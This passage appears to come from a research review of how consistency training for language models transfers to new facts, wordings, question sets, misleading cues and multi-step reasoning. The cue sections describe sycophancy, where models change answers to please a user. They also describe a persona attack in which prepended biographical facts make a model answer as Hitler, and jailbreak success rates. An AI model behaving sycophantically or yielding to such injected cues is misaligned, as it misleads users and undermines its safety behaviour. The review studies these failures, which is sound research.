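| Factual accuracy | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Implication | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Negation | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Reverse implication | 0.84 | 0.59 |

Implication transferred about as well as it had to new animals. The negation score improved but stayed below 0.5, the score for random guessing, although the same loss had raised it to 0.82 on the BeliefBank test. Calanzone and colleagues don't report scores for the six classes themselves, so the model may never have learned negation on them. The drop in reverse implication is hard to interpret because the formula for that score is faulty.

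The test facts also favour a model that copies the parent's answer. A test that included exceptions, such as whales, which are mammals but don't live on land, would show whether the model applies a rule only where it holds or everywhere.

### New wordings

Consistency under rewording is itself a relation, and the paraphrase check tests it. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, built an early benchmark for it, ParaRel. It has 328 phrasings for 38 kinds of fact, such as a person's place of birth, each written as a sentence with a gap for the model to fill. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) explains that the benchmark measures consistency only on facts with a single right answer, and that the model must choose from a fixed list of candidates.

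All the models that Elazar and colleagues tested were poor at answering consistently across different phrasings of a fact, and much worse on some kinds of fact than on others. Training on the phrasings of some kinds of fact improved consistency on the rest. Sentences about birthplaces, for example, share little vocabulary with sentences about official languages, so this is better evidence of a general habit than improvement on a new animal would be. But because the kinds of fact differ so much in difficulty, the size of the gain depends on which ones are in the test.

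A trained relation can also fail completely when the wording changes. The version of Llama-2 7B that Calanzone and colleagues trained on negation alone did well with two pairs of answer words but failed with the two pairs that had probably not appeared in its training, even though the animals were equally new in all four tests.

### A different collection of questions

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) tests whether paraphrase consistency carries over from one collection of questions to another. A team at Capital One and the University of Maryland studied systems that look up documents for each question and use a language model to answer from them. Rewording a question often changes which documents these systems find, which adds another source of inconsistency.

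Con-RAG trains a model with reinforcement learning. The model answers several paraphrases of a question, and each answer is rewarded for sharing words with the answers to the other paraphrases. For questions with long, open-ended answers, the reward doesn't depend on whether the answers are true, so the model could earn it with a vague reply that fits any question. To prevent this, Con-RAG also penalizes the model for drifting far from its original version.

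Llama-3.1 8B was trained on either ELI5 or Natural Questions, two collections of open-ended questions, and tested on both. A larger model judged whether two answers gave the same core information and whether each answer was correct. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Tested on | Measure | No training | Trained on the same collection | Trained on the other collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
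| ELI5 | Agreement between paraphrases | 62.8 | 72.7 | 69.5 |
| ELI5 | Accuracy | 74 | 78 | 74 |
| Natural Questions | Agreement between paraphrases | 53.2 | 59.3 | 56.8 |
| Natural Questions | Accuracy | 61 | 59 | 57 |

Training on Natural Questions gave about two thirds of the full gain in agreement on ELI5, and training on ELI5 gave about three fifths of the full gain on Natural Questions. When the model received the same documents for every paraphrase, to isolate its own sensitivity to wording, about half of the gain carried over in each direction.

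The team argues that a model that had only learned to give safe, generic answers would lose much of its accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset. The trained model lost none on ELI5 and four points on Natural Questions, which is reasonable evidence against such a collapse. However, the accuracy figures are all whole percentages, which suggests a test of about 100 questions, and four points could be noise on a test that small.

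The team acknowledges that the method can make a model consistently wrong, and considers this better than being wrong in a different way each time. That may be true for users who want predictable answers, but it's worse for testers who rely on contradictions to find errors, because a consistent error doesn't produce any.

### Producing an answer and judging it

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" to "what is 7+8?" and then "False" to "7+8=15, True or False". Li, Shrivastava and colleagues studied this kind of mismatch between the answers a model generates and the answers it accepts as correct in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (2023).

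The relation is broader than negation or implication, which link statements written in advance. Here the model judges whatever it has just produced, so the same check applies to arithmetic, trivia or humour. However, the score reflects skill as well as consistency. If a model tries to make a sentence funnier, fails, and then correctly judges the original to be funnier, it counts as inconsistent even though it failed at the task without contradicting itself.

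A model could pass a naive consistency check by approving every answer. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues prevent this by randomly asking the model for either a correct or an incorrect answer. The model is consistent if it later judges the answer to be the kind requested, so approving every answer scores only 50%. For other tasks, they ask the model to choose between two texts shown in random order.

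Their training method needs no correct answers either. They collected pairs of answers and judgments from Alpaca-30B, an open model from 2023, kept only the consistent pairs, trained the model on those, and repeated the process. After three rounds, average consistency over six tasks rose from 65% to 94%. A control model trained on all the pairs stayed at 63%.

Three of the models were also tested on material outside their training sets. The question-answering model was trained on one trivia collection and tested on Natural Questions. The rewriting model had to produce and judge new styles, such as "insightful". The third model, trained to give harmless replies to harmful questions, was tested on new categories of such questions.

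| Task | Trained material, before → after | New material, before → after | Control, new material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 79.9% → 96.4% | 71.4% → 86.1% | 68.3% |
| Rewriting in a style | 75.9% → 93.9% | 65.9% → 87.1% | 70.3% |
| Harmful questions | 51.6% → 82.8% | 75.3% → 89.9% | 75.7% |

Li, Shrivastava and colleagues report an average gain of 15% on new material, but the figures in their table give nearly 17 points. The control gained almost nothing, so the improvement doesn't come from extra training as such.

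They describe the new styles as unseen tasks, which overstates how new they are. Only the request changes, from "more humorous" to "more insightful", so this is closer to swapping the animal in "Is a sparrow a bird?" than to changing the form of the question. Question answering is the more demanding test. After training, the model scored about ten points lower on it than on the trained collection, although part of that gap existed before training.

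### Misleading cues

Adding an irrelevant remark to a question does not change the right answer, so a consistent model should not change its answer either, but models often do. For example, they tend to agree with a user who mentions a preferred answer, which is called *sycophancy*. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 to resist one such cue and tested it on eight others.

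The researchers first recorded the model's reasoning on ordinary questions. They then added a user's suggestion that a certain answer was right, and trained the model to reproduce its original reasoning despite the suggestion. They chose the suggested answer at random, so it was sometimes correct, and the model could not succeed by always rejecting it. They tested the model on question datasets that were not used in training.

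The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the model picked a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. The last two cues have no target answer, so their rows show how often the model changed its answer. The control model had an equal amount of extra training on its own answers to ordinary prompts.

| Cue | Before training | Control | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
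| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black squares beside the right answers in the examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Misleading pattern in examples about bets | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Wrong answer inserted as the model's own | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Order of two options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
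| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

Chua and colleagues report a 37% reduction on the untrained cues. The control produced a 12% reduction, so about a third of the 37% may come from extra training of any kind.

The gains vary widely, and Chua and colleagues find no obvious pattern in them. The training greatly reduced the bias from black squares in the prompt and from the question "Are you sure?", though neither resembles a suggested answer. It did little against an argument for a wrong answer, perhaps because the model copies the faulty steps instead of fixing on an option. It did not reduce the bias from the order of the options, where the prompt contains no added text that the model could learn to ignore.

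The reduction on untrained cues depended partly on how varied the training prompts were. Chua and colleagues phrased the user's suggestion in 64 slightly different ways and placed it at different points in the prompt. When they used only one version, the reduction fell from 37% to 20%, not far above the control.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They compared training on the model's answers with training on its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. The activation method penalizes differences between the activations with and without the cue, over the text that both prompts share at the end.

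Activations from the clean prompt were first copied into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, as it read the misleading prompt, to see what a perfect match would achieve. The model then resisted the user's suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying the activations of a single layer gave only 65%, so the cue evidently affects the answer through many layers.

Both training methods made the models less sycophantic on MMLU, a general knowledge test that the training had not used, without lowering their accuracy. Training on answers slightly raised accuracy in two of the models. The sycophancy test used the same kind of cue as the training, so the results are evidence of transfer to new questions but not to new cues.

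Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, tested much wider transfer. In one experiment they put 32 harmless biographical facts about a famous person before a question, which usually made a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model answer as that person. Using only facts about Hitler, they trained the model to answer as it would without the facts. Training on the model's answers stopped it from adopting the identity of any of the 44 people in the test, 43 of whom had not appeared in training. Training on facts about Gandhi worked equally well.

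However, none of their methods stopped the attack when the facts came after the question instead of before it, even though the training still worked when Mozart replaced Hitler. The negation model failed similarly on new answer words.

Gautam and colleagues also trained a model against *jailbreaks*, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get around a model's safety rules. This cut the effect of a user's suggested answer to 42% of its original size. But the model did not become more resistant to jailbreaks, which succeeded 51% of the time after training and 49% before, so it is unclear what transferred. Training the model to stay calm when a user keeps rejecting its answers left 94% of the suggestion's effect.

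### Which changes a trained relation survives

The studies use different scores, but most can be roughly compared by the share of inconsistencies that training removed. The table compares this share on trained material with that after one kind of change. For cues, the trained material is the suggested answer.

| What changed | Study | Trained material | Changed material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things, implication (Macaw-Large) | Calanzone and colleagues | 100% | 94% |
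| Things, negation (Llama-2 7B, joint training) | Calanzone and colleagues | 78% | 73% |
| Things, implication (Llama-2 7B, joint training) | Calanzone and colleagues | 71% | 56% |
| Categories of harmful question | Li, Shrivastava and colleagues | 64% | 59% |
| Writing styles | Li, Shrivastava and colleagues | 75% | 62% |
| Question collection, judging own answers | Li, Shrivastava and colleagues | 82% | 51% |
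| Question collection, paraphrases (ELI5) | *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* | 27% | 18% |
| Misleading cue | Chua and colleagues | 86% | 37% |

The effect of training shrinks least when a familiar sentence has a new subject. On average, it shrinks by about a third on a new collection of questions and by more than half with a new kind of cue. In some cases the training did not transfer at all, and those cases all involved a change of form: the answer words were unfamiliar, the facts were in a different position, or the bias came with no text for the model to ignore.

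This is mostly what we would expect if the training had only patched a specific bias. But a patch for suggested answers should not help with black squares or "Are you sure?", so the training must generalize somewhat beyond the pattern it targeted. It also generalizes further when the training prompts vary more, so a failure to transfer may be due to narrow training data as much as to a limit of the model.

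## Transfer from single inferences to chains of inferences

A model can accept every step of an argument and still reject the conclusion. Small errors at each step can add up, but a more basic cause is that a model may store two facts without combining them. Suppose it has learned that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing. If it names another city when asked where Russ's spouse was born, its answer is inconsistent with those two facts. Training on single steps prevents this only if the model also combines them.

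### Chains of scientific explanation

Calanzone and colleagues tested their trained versions of Llama-2 7B on EntailmentBank without further training. They used 302 of its explanations, each a tree of statements up to five levels deep. In one tree, "melting is a kind of phase change" and "the ice melts" imply that the ice undergoes a phase change. Together with the premise that phase changes do not change mass, this implies that the ice keeps its mass. The trees contain 805 such steps, and a model violates a step if it accepts all the premises but not the conclusion.

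The untrained model's score fell from 0.87 at depth 1 to 0.63 at depth 5. The version trained on implication scored 0.98 at every depth. The version trained on implication and negation stayed at about 0.69, and the version trained on negation alone stayed at about 0.51. Calanzone and colleagues conclude that training on a type of rule generalizes to unseen rules of the same type.

The test cannot establish this, because every statement in it is true. A model that always answers "yes" never rejects a conclusion, so it gets a perfect score. The appendix gives the results for each pair of answer words and counts of the models' 2,635 answers. In the table, the arrows run from depth 1 to depth 5.

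| Training | Score, "true/false" | Share answered "true" | Score, "yes/no" | Share answered "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 → 0.80 | 23% | 1.00 → 0.46 | 45% |
| Negation | 0.03 → 0.05 | 36% | 0.99 → 0.99 | 96% |
| Implication | 0.97 → 0.97 | 93% | 0.99 → 0.99 | 97% |
| Both | 0.75 → 0.74 | 33% | 0.62 → 0.64 | 79% |

With "yes" and "no", neither the implication version nor the negation version ever answered "no", and both scored 0.99, although the negation version had no training on implication. The negation version's average of 0.51 combines that score with one close to zero, from another format in which the model gave an unusable reply to 1,695 statements.

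The untrained model's decline with depth also comes from one format, "yes" and "no", in which it gave 1,441 unusable replies and answered "no" only six times. With "true" and "false", its score rose slightly with depth. If unusable replies count as rejections, as they did in the experiment on Macaw, the decline mostly reflects the model's failure to answer in the required form.

The implication version distinguished true statements about animals and plants from false ones, so its "yes" answers on EntailmentBank may partly reflect knowledge. But it also gave almost every statement the same answer as its negation, so it might accept "the mass of the ice will change" as readily as "the mass of the ice will not change." A test with false conclusions would show whether it does. The score also measures each step separately, so even a valid score would not show that the model connects the first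 premises to the final conclusion.

### Two learned steps in one inference

An older experiment by Yanaka, Mineshima and Inui (2021), *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality*, comes closer to testing composition. They trained models on two kinds of inference separately, then tested them on the combination.

One kind of inference depends on the verb. "Someone realized that a boy was playing a guitar" implies that a boy was playing a guitar, but it would not if "realized" were replaced with "hoped". The other kind depends on the content. For example, "a boy was playing a guitar" implies "a kid was playing a guitar". The combined inference, from "someone realized that a boy was playing a guitar" to "a kid was playing a guitar", holds only if both steps hold.

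After training on sentences based on picture descriptions, BERT got 99% of new verb inferences and 89% of new content inferences right. The table compares its accuracy on the combinations with that of people who judged a sample of 960.

| Does the verb step hold? | Does the content step hold? | Does the combination hold? | BERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% | 98.8% |
| Yes | No | No | 8.9% | 98.8% |
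| No | Yes | No | 100% | 44.9% |
| No | No | No | 100% | 99.6% |

BERT seems to have used only the verb and copied the answer from similar training cases. This gives the right answer in every row except the one where the verb step holds and the content step fails. In one such case, the question is whether "someone remembered that a cat was playing with a device" implies that a boy was playing in the mud. BERT's overall accuracy of 77% doesn't reveal this failure, because copying the verb's answer would score 75%.

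People made a different mistake, often treating "someone believed that a man is jumping off a low wall" as evidence that the man was jumping.

Yanaka and colleagues then added some combined examples to the training, and examples with only four verbs brought BERT to 100% accuracy. To test whether BERT was now chaining the steps, they repeated the training without the content inferences. Accuracy improved again. Since BERT didn't need one of the two steps it was supposed to combine, they concluded that it was matching new cases to familiar ones. This control is less convincing than the table, because with a verb such as "know" the combined inference has the same answer as its content step, so the combined examples teach that step too.

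### Combining two stored facts without writing

To say where Russ's spouse was born without writing out its reasoning, a model has to find the spouse and then the birthplace within a single pass through its layers. Researchers call this latent reasoning.

Real facts make poor tests of chained inference because the model may have seen the answer in training. For example, from the many texts that mention Scarlett Johansson and the United States together, a model could guess that the Summer Olympics in the year she was born were held in the United States. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore exclude questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

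Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided the problem by inventing 693 chains of facts like the one about Russ, Hay and Showing. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on the single facts. For 450 of the chains, they also trained the models on two-step questions, with and without written reasoning, so that the models could learn to combine facts. They then tested the models on two-step questions about the other 243 chains.

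All four models recalled the single facts. On the two-step questions, they did well when they could reason in writing but no better than chance when they could not. Balesni and colleagues tried two ways to help Llama 3, and neither worked. They stored the marriage facts in earlier layers than the birthplaces, since the model needs them in that order, and they trained it to represent the spouse's name internally at the right moment.

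The models could sometimes combine two facts when the task was easier, either because the facts had appeared in the same training document, because both were in the prompt, or because one of them was real. For example, after learning that a fictional Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. A failure on invented facts therefore doesn't show that a model never combines facts this way.

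### Whether longer training produces composition

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied composition in a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They trained it from scratch on 40,000 invented single facts and many two-step facts. The two-step facts used 95% of the single facts, so the model saw the other 5% only on their own.

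The model had fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but until then it correctly answered at most 9.2% of new two-step questions that combined facts from the 95%. After about 50 times as many steps, it answered nearly all of them correctly, a delayed improvement that researchers call *grokking*. On questions that combined facts from the other 5%, its accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

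Wang and colleagues traced both results to where the network stores facts. Its lower layers look up the first fact, such as the marriage, and its upper layers use the result to look up the birthplace. The upper layers therefore need their own copy of each birthplace they look up. During training, they gain copies only of facts that were the last step of some two-step question, and none of the 5% were.

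Storage also explains why the model eventually stopped memorizing. The training set had 38,000 single facts from the 95% group and 7.2 times as many two-step facts, so memorizing it meant storing over 310,000 items. Storing only the single facts, in both halves of the network, takes at most 76,000. Training penalized large weights, which favours the more compact solution in the long run.

This suggests that the mix of training data matters more than the length of training. With 18 two-step facts for each single fact, the model scored 96.7% on new questions before it had finished fitting the training data. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) likewise reports that enough two-step examples give the same transfer without grokking.

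The model failed on the 5% only when the steps had to happen in order. When the task was to compare two entities, it did transfer to facts it had seen only on their own, because the same layers can look up both facts.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that their model needed training on two-step questions that used the second fact, but not on ones that used the first. In terms of the earlier example, the model could answer a question about Russ's spouse if its training had used Hay's birthplace as the last step of other two-step questions, even if it had seen Russ's marriage only on its own. When it had seen the birthplace only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance.

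They then built a network that passes the text through the same layers twice. The second pass can use facts stored during ordinary training because it looks them up in the same layers as the first. Accuracy rose to 97% when only the last fact lacked practice and to 84% when both did. On sentences about real entities, a version based on Llama's design reached 74% and 62% in these two cases.

If consistency training works the same way, an ordinary transformer trained to respect single links will respect a chain of them only if training also used those links inside chains.

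### Newer models without written reasoning

Composition of this kind barely emerges in mid-sized models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a prompt of seven short sentences that gives the birth years of three people, names someone else born in the same year as each, and asks for the birth year of one of those others. Guessing among the three years is right 33.3% of the time. After general training on a trillion tokens, only transformers with 8 billion parameters did better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of background text came with the question.

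Much larger models do better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested models on questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. The models had to answer immediately, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
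| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300. This filler is unrelated to the question but gives the model more computation before it answers. Without the filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. There is a small chance that Gemini's scores are too high, because Greenblatt could not switch off its reasoning and had to work around this.

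The models again did worse when they had to use the result of one step in the next than when they only had to combine separate facts. When asked for the sum of two numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. When asked to name the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, they were right only 7.3% and 36.0% of the time.

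Later in 2026, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reported that GPT-6 Astra's limit was roughly four to five steps, even when some of the facts were fairly rare, compared with two to three for GPT-5.6 Sol. The post suggests that looping, in which a network reuses its layers, may help greatly with this kind of reasoning. That would fit Zhang and colleagues' results, but it remains a hypothesis about Astra.

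None of these gains came from consistency training, so a study that tests trained models on chains needs a control here too.

### What written reasoning changes

Written reasoning lets a model get around the problem of storage. When it writes that Russ is married to Hay, the name "Hay" becomes part of the text. The model then only has to continue a sentence about Hay's birthplace, which is the form in which it learned that fact. Each step takes a single lookup, and the next step can use the result because it is in the text.

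The advantage of written reasoning has grown as models have improved. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without letting them reason in writing. GPT-5.5 had a 50% success rate on questions that take people about three minutes. This time horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019. The horizon with written reasoning has grown about twice as fast since GPT-4.

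However, writing out the steps does not change the model's parameters. The models that Balesni and colleagues trained could derive the birthplace of Russ's spouse in writing, but still guessed when asked for it directly. A consistent written argument therefore shows that the model can derive the conclusion from its stored facts, but not that its direct answers agree with that conclusion.

Written reasoning can also go wrong, as Gu and Chen found with GPT-5.4 on questions about "all" and "some". A model that reasons from scratch on each question can start from different premises each time, so two valid arguments can reach conflicting conclusions.

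This makes the results of consistency training harder to interpret for models that reason in writing. If chains become more consistent, the model may have learned to reason more carefully, or its direct answers may have changed. Asking the same questions with and without written reasoning, before and after training, would distinguish these explanations.

### Training on conclusions that the model has written

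A model's written conclusions can become stored facts if it trains on them. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, do this in four steps:

1. They start with a statement, which comes either from the model itself or from a trusted source.
2. They prompt the model to write further statements that the first one implies or contradicts.
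3. They ask the model how likely each statement is to be true, and select the most probable set of truth values that respects all the implications and contradictions.
4. They train the model on the statements that come out as true.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "country music originated in the United Kingdom", 0.3 to "the UK is famous for country music", which the first statement implies, and 0.8 to "country music originated in the United States", which contradicts the first. If the first statement is true, the second must be true and the third false, and this combination has a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036. If the first is false, the most probable combination has the second false and the third true, with a probability of 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.224. The method therefore rejects the first statement, although the model assigned it a probability above 0.5.

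When the statements came from the model itself, this procedure raised Llama-2 7B's accuracy at judging factual claims from 71.7% to 83.5%. Without the selection in step 3, accuracy reached only 77.5%. The share of conflicting pairs in which the model called both claims true also fell, from 34.4% to 19.2%. Training only on the model's own starting statements, without implications or contradictions, lowered this share almost as much, to 20.4%, so most of the reduction did not depend on the logical relations. Training with contradictions but not implications lowered it most, to 12.0%.

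The multi-step test used MQuAKE, a benchmark that gives a model new, counterfactual facts and asks questions that combine them with what it already knows. A model told of a new prime minister, for example, should also change its answer about the prime minister's spouse. Akyürek and colleagues tried two kinds of generated statement: direct implications, which follow from the new fact, and combined implications, which also draw on related facts that the model recalls first. The table shows the share of multi-step questions the model answered correctly.

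| Training | 10 new facts | 100 new facts | 1,000 new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New facts only | 0.7% | 6.7% | 4.1% |
| Direct implications | 20.0% | 10.7% | 8.1% |
| Combined implications | 41.7% | 14.2% | 12.3% |
| Both kinds | 30.0% | 18.9% | 15.4% |

Training on the new facts alone almost never carried over to the multi-step questions. Training on implications helped, especially when the model had already combined the new fact with its background knowledge in writing. The gains shrank as the number of new facts grew, and the results for ten facts are noisy because each fact has only three test questions.

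These gains don't show that the trained model combines facts better when it answers. If the generated text names the new prime minister's spouse, the model can answer the test question by recalling that fact. The reasoning happens before training, so the method can cover only the conclusions that the model writes down.

The same limit appears with reversed statements. Models that learn "A is B" often cannot name A when given B, which is called the *reversal curse*. After ordinary training on sentences naming a celebrity's parent, Llama-2 7B could name the celebrity from the parent only 2.2% of the time. Deductive closure training raised this to 48.3%, because the model could write the reversed statement itself. For descriptions such as "the ninth Chancellor of Germany", the model got only 10.7% or 15.7% of the reversed questions right, depending on the direction of training. Akyürek and colleagues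 generated only one layer of implications, so longer chains would depend on the model's own ability to combine what it has stored.

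## Controlled training on invented facts and artificial languages

A model may give consistent answers about the real world simply because it read them all in training. Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020), in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, had BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, complete sentences about capital cities in both directions. The more consistent model's completions agreed in 59 cases and conflicted in one. But Google returned 54,800 hits for "Jakarta is the capital of Indonesia" and 1,290 for "Indonesia's capital is Jakarta", so the model could have memorized both. Texts compare the sizes of countries less often, and for those comparisons the completions agreed 54 times and conflicted 99 times.

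As in the tests of two-step questions, researchers avoid this problem by inventing facts, often training a network on them from scratch. Because they know every sentence the network has seen, a correct answer about a held-out fact must come from something it learned from the other facts. The network may have learned the intended rule or a cruder rule that gives the same answers, and researchers can use more invented facts to find out which.

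These networks are much smaller than current language models, and their training texts contain little apart from the facts under study. A large pretrained model was trained on text that uses "not" and reversed statements in many contexts, so it may succeed where a small network fails. It may also fail to learn a rule from ordinary text, even if a small network learned that rule from thousands of tidy examples. Most of the experiments use ordinary training, in which the network predicts missing words with no penalty for inconsistency. They test whether examples that obey a relation are enough to teach it.

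### Six rules, one at a time

Kassner and colleagues trained BERT from scratch on six sets of short facts, one set per rule. Each fact consisted of invented symbols for a subject, a relation and an object. In each set, half the relations obeyed the rule and the other half appeared only in random facts. The training text included nine tenths of the conclusions that followed from the rule, and the test covered the rest. The questions did not repeat the premises, so BERT had to recall them from training. The table translates the symbols into English and gives precision, the share of BERT's top answers that were right.

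| Rule | Example | Precision on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | "Barack married Michelle", so "Michelle married Barack" | 98.4% |
| Equivalence | "A bird can fly", so "a bird is able to fly" | 98.3% |
| Inversion | "John loves soccer", so "soccer thrills John" | 87.2% |
| Implication | "A dog is a mammal", so "a dog has hair" | 80.5% |
| Negation | "Jupiter is big", so "Jupiter is not small" | 20.5% |
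| Composition | "A leopard is faster than a sheep" and "a sheep is faster than a snail", so "a leopard is faster than a snail" | 0.01% |

The high score for symmetry is misleading. When Kassner and colleagues reversed the random facts, BERT completed nearly all of those too, so it had learned to treat every relation as symmetric. If the relations had included "is the parent of", BERT would have inferred from "Anna is the parent of Ben" that Ben is the parent of Anna.

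BERT had seen no evidence that any relation runs only one way, so Kassner and colleagues added relations that clearly did. BERT could learn to swap subject and object, but not when to do so. It memorized the added facts but recognized only 14.9% of held-out ones as one-way and reversed the rest. In the inversion experiment, similar counterevidence cut precision on the correct inferences from 87% to 17%.

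If consistency training on symmetry taught a model to reverse every relation, the model would make errors on relations that aren't symmetric. For example, it would infer from "every bird is an animal" that every animal is a bird.

The experiment on negation used pairs of opposites, such as "big" and "small". BERT did badly with 1,000 attributes but reached 91% when Kassner and colleagues cut the number to 125, which left far fewer combinations to learn. To test whether BERT understood "not" itself, they then added attributes without opposites and used them in random facts, some with "not" and some without. After training, they inserted "not" into the plain facts and removed it from the others. In 38% of cases BERT still gave the same completion, accepting both a statement and its denial, although it continued to handle the opposites. Kassner and colleagues conclude that BERT had learned which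 words occur together rather than a general concept of negation. The version of Llama-2 that Calanzone and colleagues trained on implication made the same mistake on a much larger scale.

The implication test also measured only whether BERT could apply familiar "if, then" rules to new subjects. For example, BERT had seen many things that were mammals and had hair, and it then had to infer that another mammal had hair. Kassner and colleagues say that negation with few attributes becomes very similar to implication, so BERT may have succeeded at both by learning fixed links between particular attributes.

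Composition failed almost completely, as it did in most of the experiments on two-step questions. It improved when Kassner and colleagues sorted the entities into groups of ten interchangeable members and stated which entities belonged together, with precision peaking at 76%. Experiments that use bare lists of facts can therefore understate what a network would learn from richer text.

Each copy of BERT saw only one rule, so the study does not measure cross-relation transfer.

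### Contradiction with the sentences swapped

Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell (2020), in *Probing Linguistic Systematicity*, built an artificial language in which a network can recognize some contradictions without knowing what every word means. For example, "all blickets wug" contradicts "some blickets don't wug", whatever "blicket" and "wug" mean.

Goodwin and colleagues trained four networks to read two sentences and choose one of seven relations between them. The relations include entailment, equivalence and the strict form of contradiction, in which exactly one of the two sentences is true. Each sentence has a quantifier such as "all" or "some", a noun and a verb, and may also have modifiers and "not". The words came in blocks with six nouns and six verbs each, and the quantifiers and "not" kept the same meaning in every block. The networks trained on 20 or 185 blocks and were then tested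 on 20 blocks of new words. They were recurrent and convolutional networks, not transformers.

The networks were right 93% to 96% of the time on new sentences made of familiar words. Goodwin and colleagues then took the sentence pairs with new words that a network had labelled correctly, and swapped the two sentences. A contradiction remains a contradiction after the swap, but with the smaller training set, the best network recognized it in 66.92% of cases and the other three in 57% to 63%. With about nine times as much training data, the best score rose to 84.27%.

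The networks could generally handle swapping. Each was right at least 87% of the time on every one of the other six relations, even entailment, where swapping reverses the correct label.

Performance on contradiction also varied greatly with the nouns and verbs. For the best network, the standard deviation between blocks was 31 percentage points with the smaller training set, although the blocks differed only in which meaningless symbols they contained. In these networks, the effect of words like "all" and "not" evidently depended on the words around them.

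The swap test counts only pairs that a network has already labelled correctly, so a network can score well on it while recognizing few contradictions. The network with the best swap-test score after the smaller training set recognized only 24% of contradictions between sentences that shared the same new noun and verb, whereas another recognized 91%. A shortage of examples may also explain part of the weakness. The training sets contained the seven relations in unequal numbers, and strict contradictions were probably rare because they require closely matched sentences.

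### The reversal curse

Swapping the order of a statement poses a different problem when a model has to recall a stored fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts about celebrities, such as "the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 phrasings that all put the name and description in the same order. When the description came first in training, GPT-3 gave the correct name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the correct description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, it gave the correct description from the name 50.0% of the time, but never the correct name from the description. After name-first training, it also assigned the correct name no more probability than a random one.

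The training data also contained 30 other facts in both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements are reversible. That did not help, and neither did larger models or a larger dataset.

The same kind of model easily reverses a fact stated in its prompt. Berglund and colleagues attribute the difference to training on "A is B", which adjusts the model to predict B after A but does not require it to predict A after B.

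Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. When given the celebrity, it named the parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, in 79% of cases, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity in only 33%. They call this evidence tentative because nobody outside OpenAI knows which sentences were in GPT-4's training data. Its training may also have taught it to withhold personal information, although Llama-1 models without such training showed a similar gap.

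### When reversals of some facts make others reversible

Thirty facts in both orders may be too few to teach a rule, so later studies used many more. *Latent learning* (2025) describes a dataset of 1,000 invented entities and 20 relations, each with a reverse relation. A network trains on all 20,000 facts in the forward direction and on 19,800 of their reversals, and is tested on the other 200. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained a transformer on this dataset to predict the next word. Its accuracy on the 200 untrained reversals stayed near 0%.

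*RECALL* (2025) reports a similar failure in an eight-layer transformer and concludes that next-word training cannot produce reversal, even with examples of it. That conclusion is too strong, given the results in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025). Wang and Sun trained standard transformers on one group of entities in both directions and on another group in one direction only. When each entity was a single symbol with its own learned vector, the networks usually ranked the right answer at or near the top for the missing reversals. Their mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was between 0.81 and 0.98. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever point in training gave the best test score.

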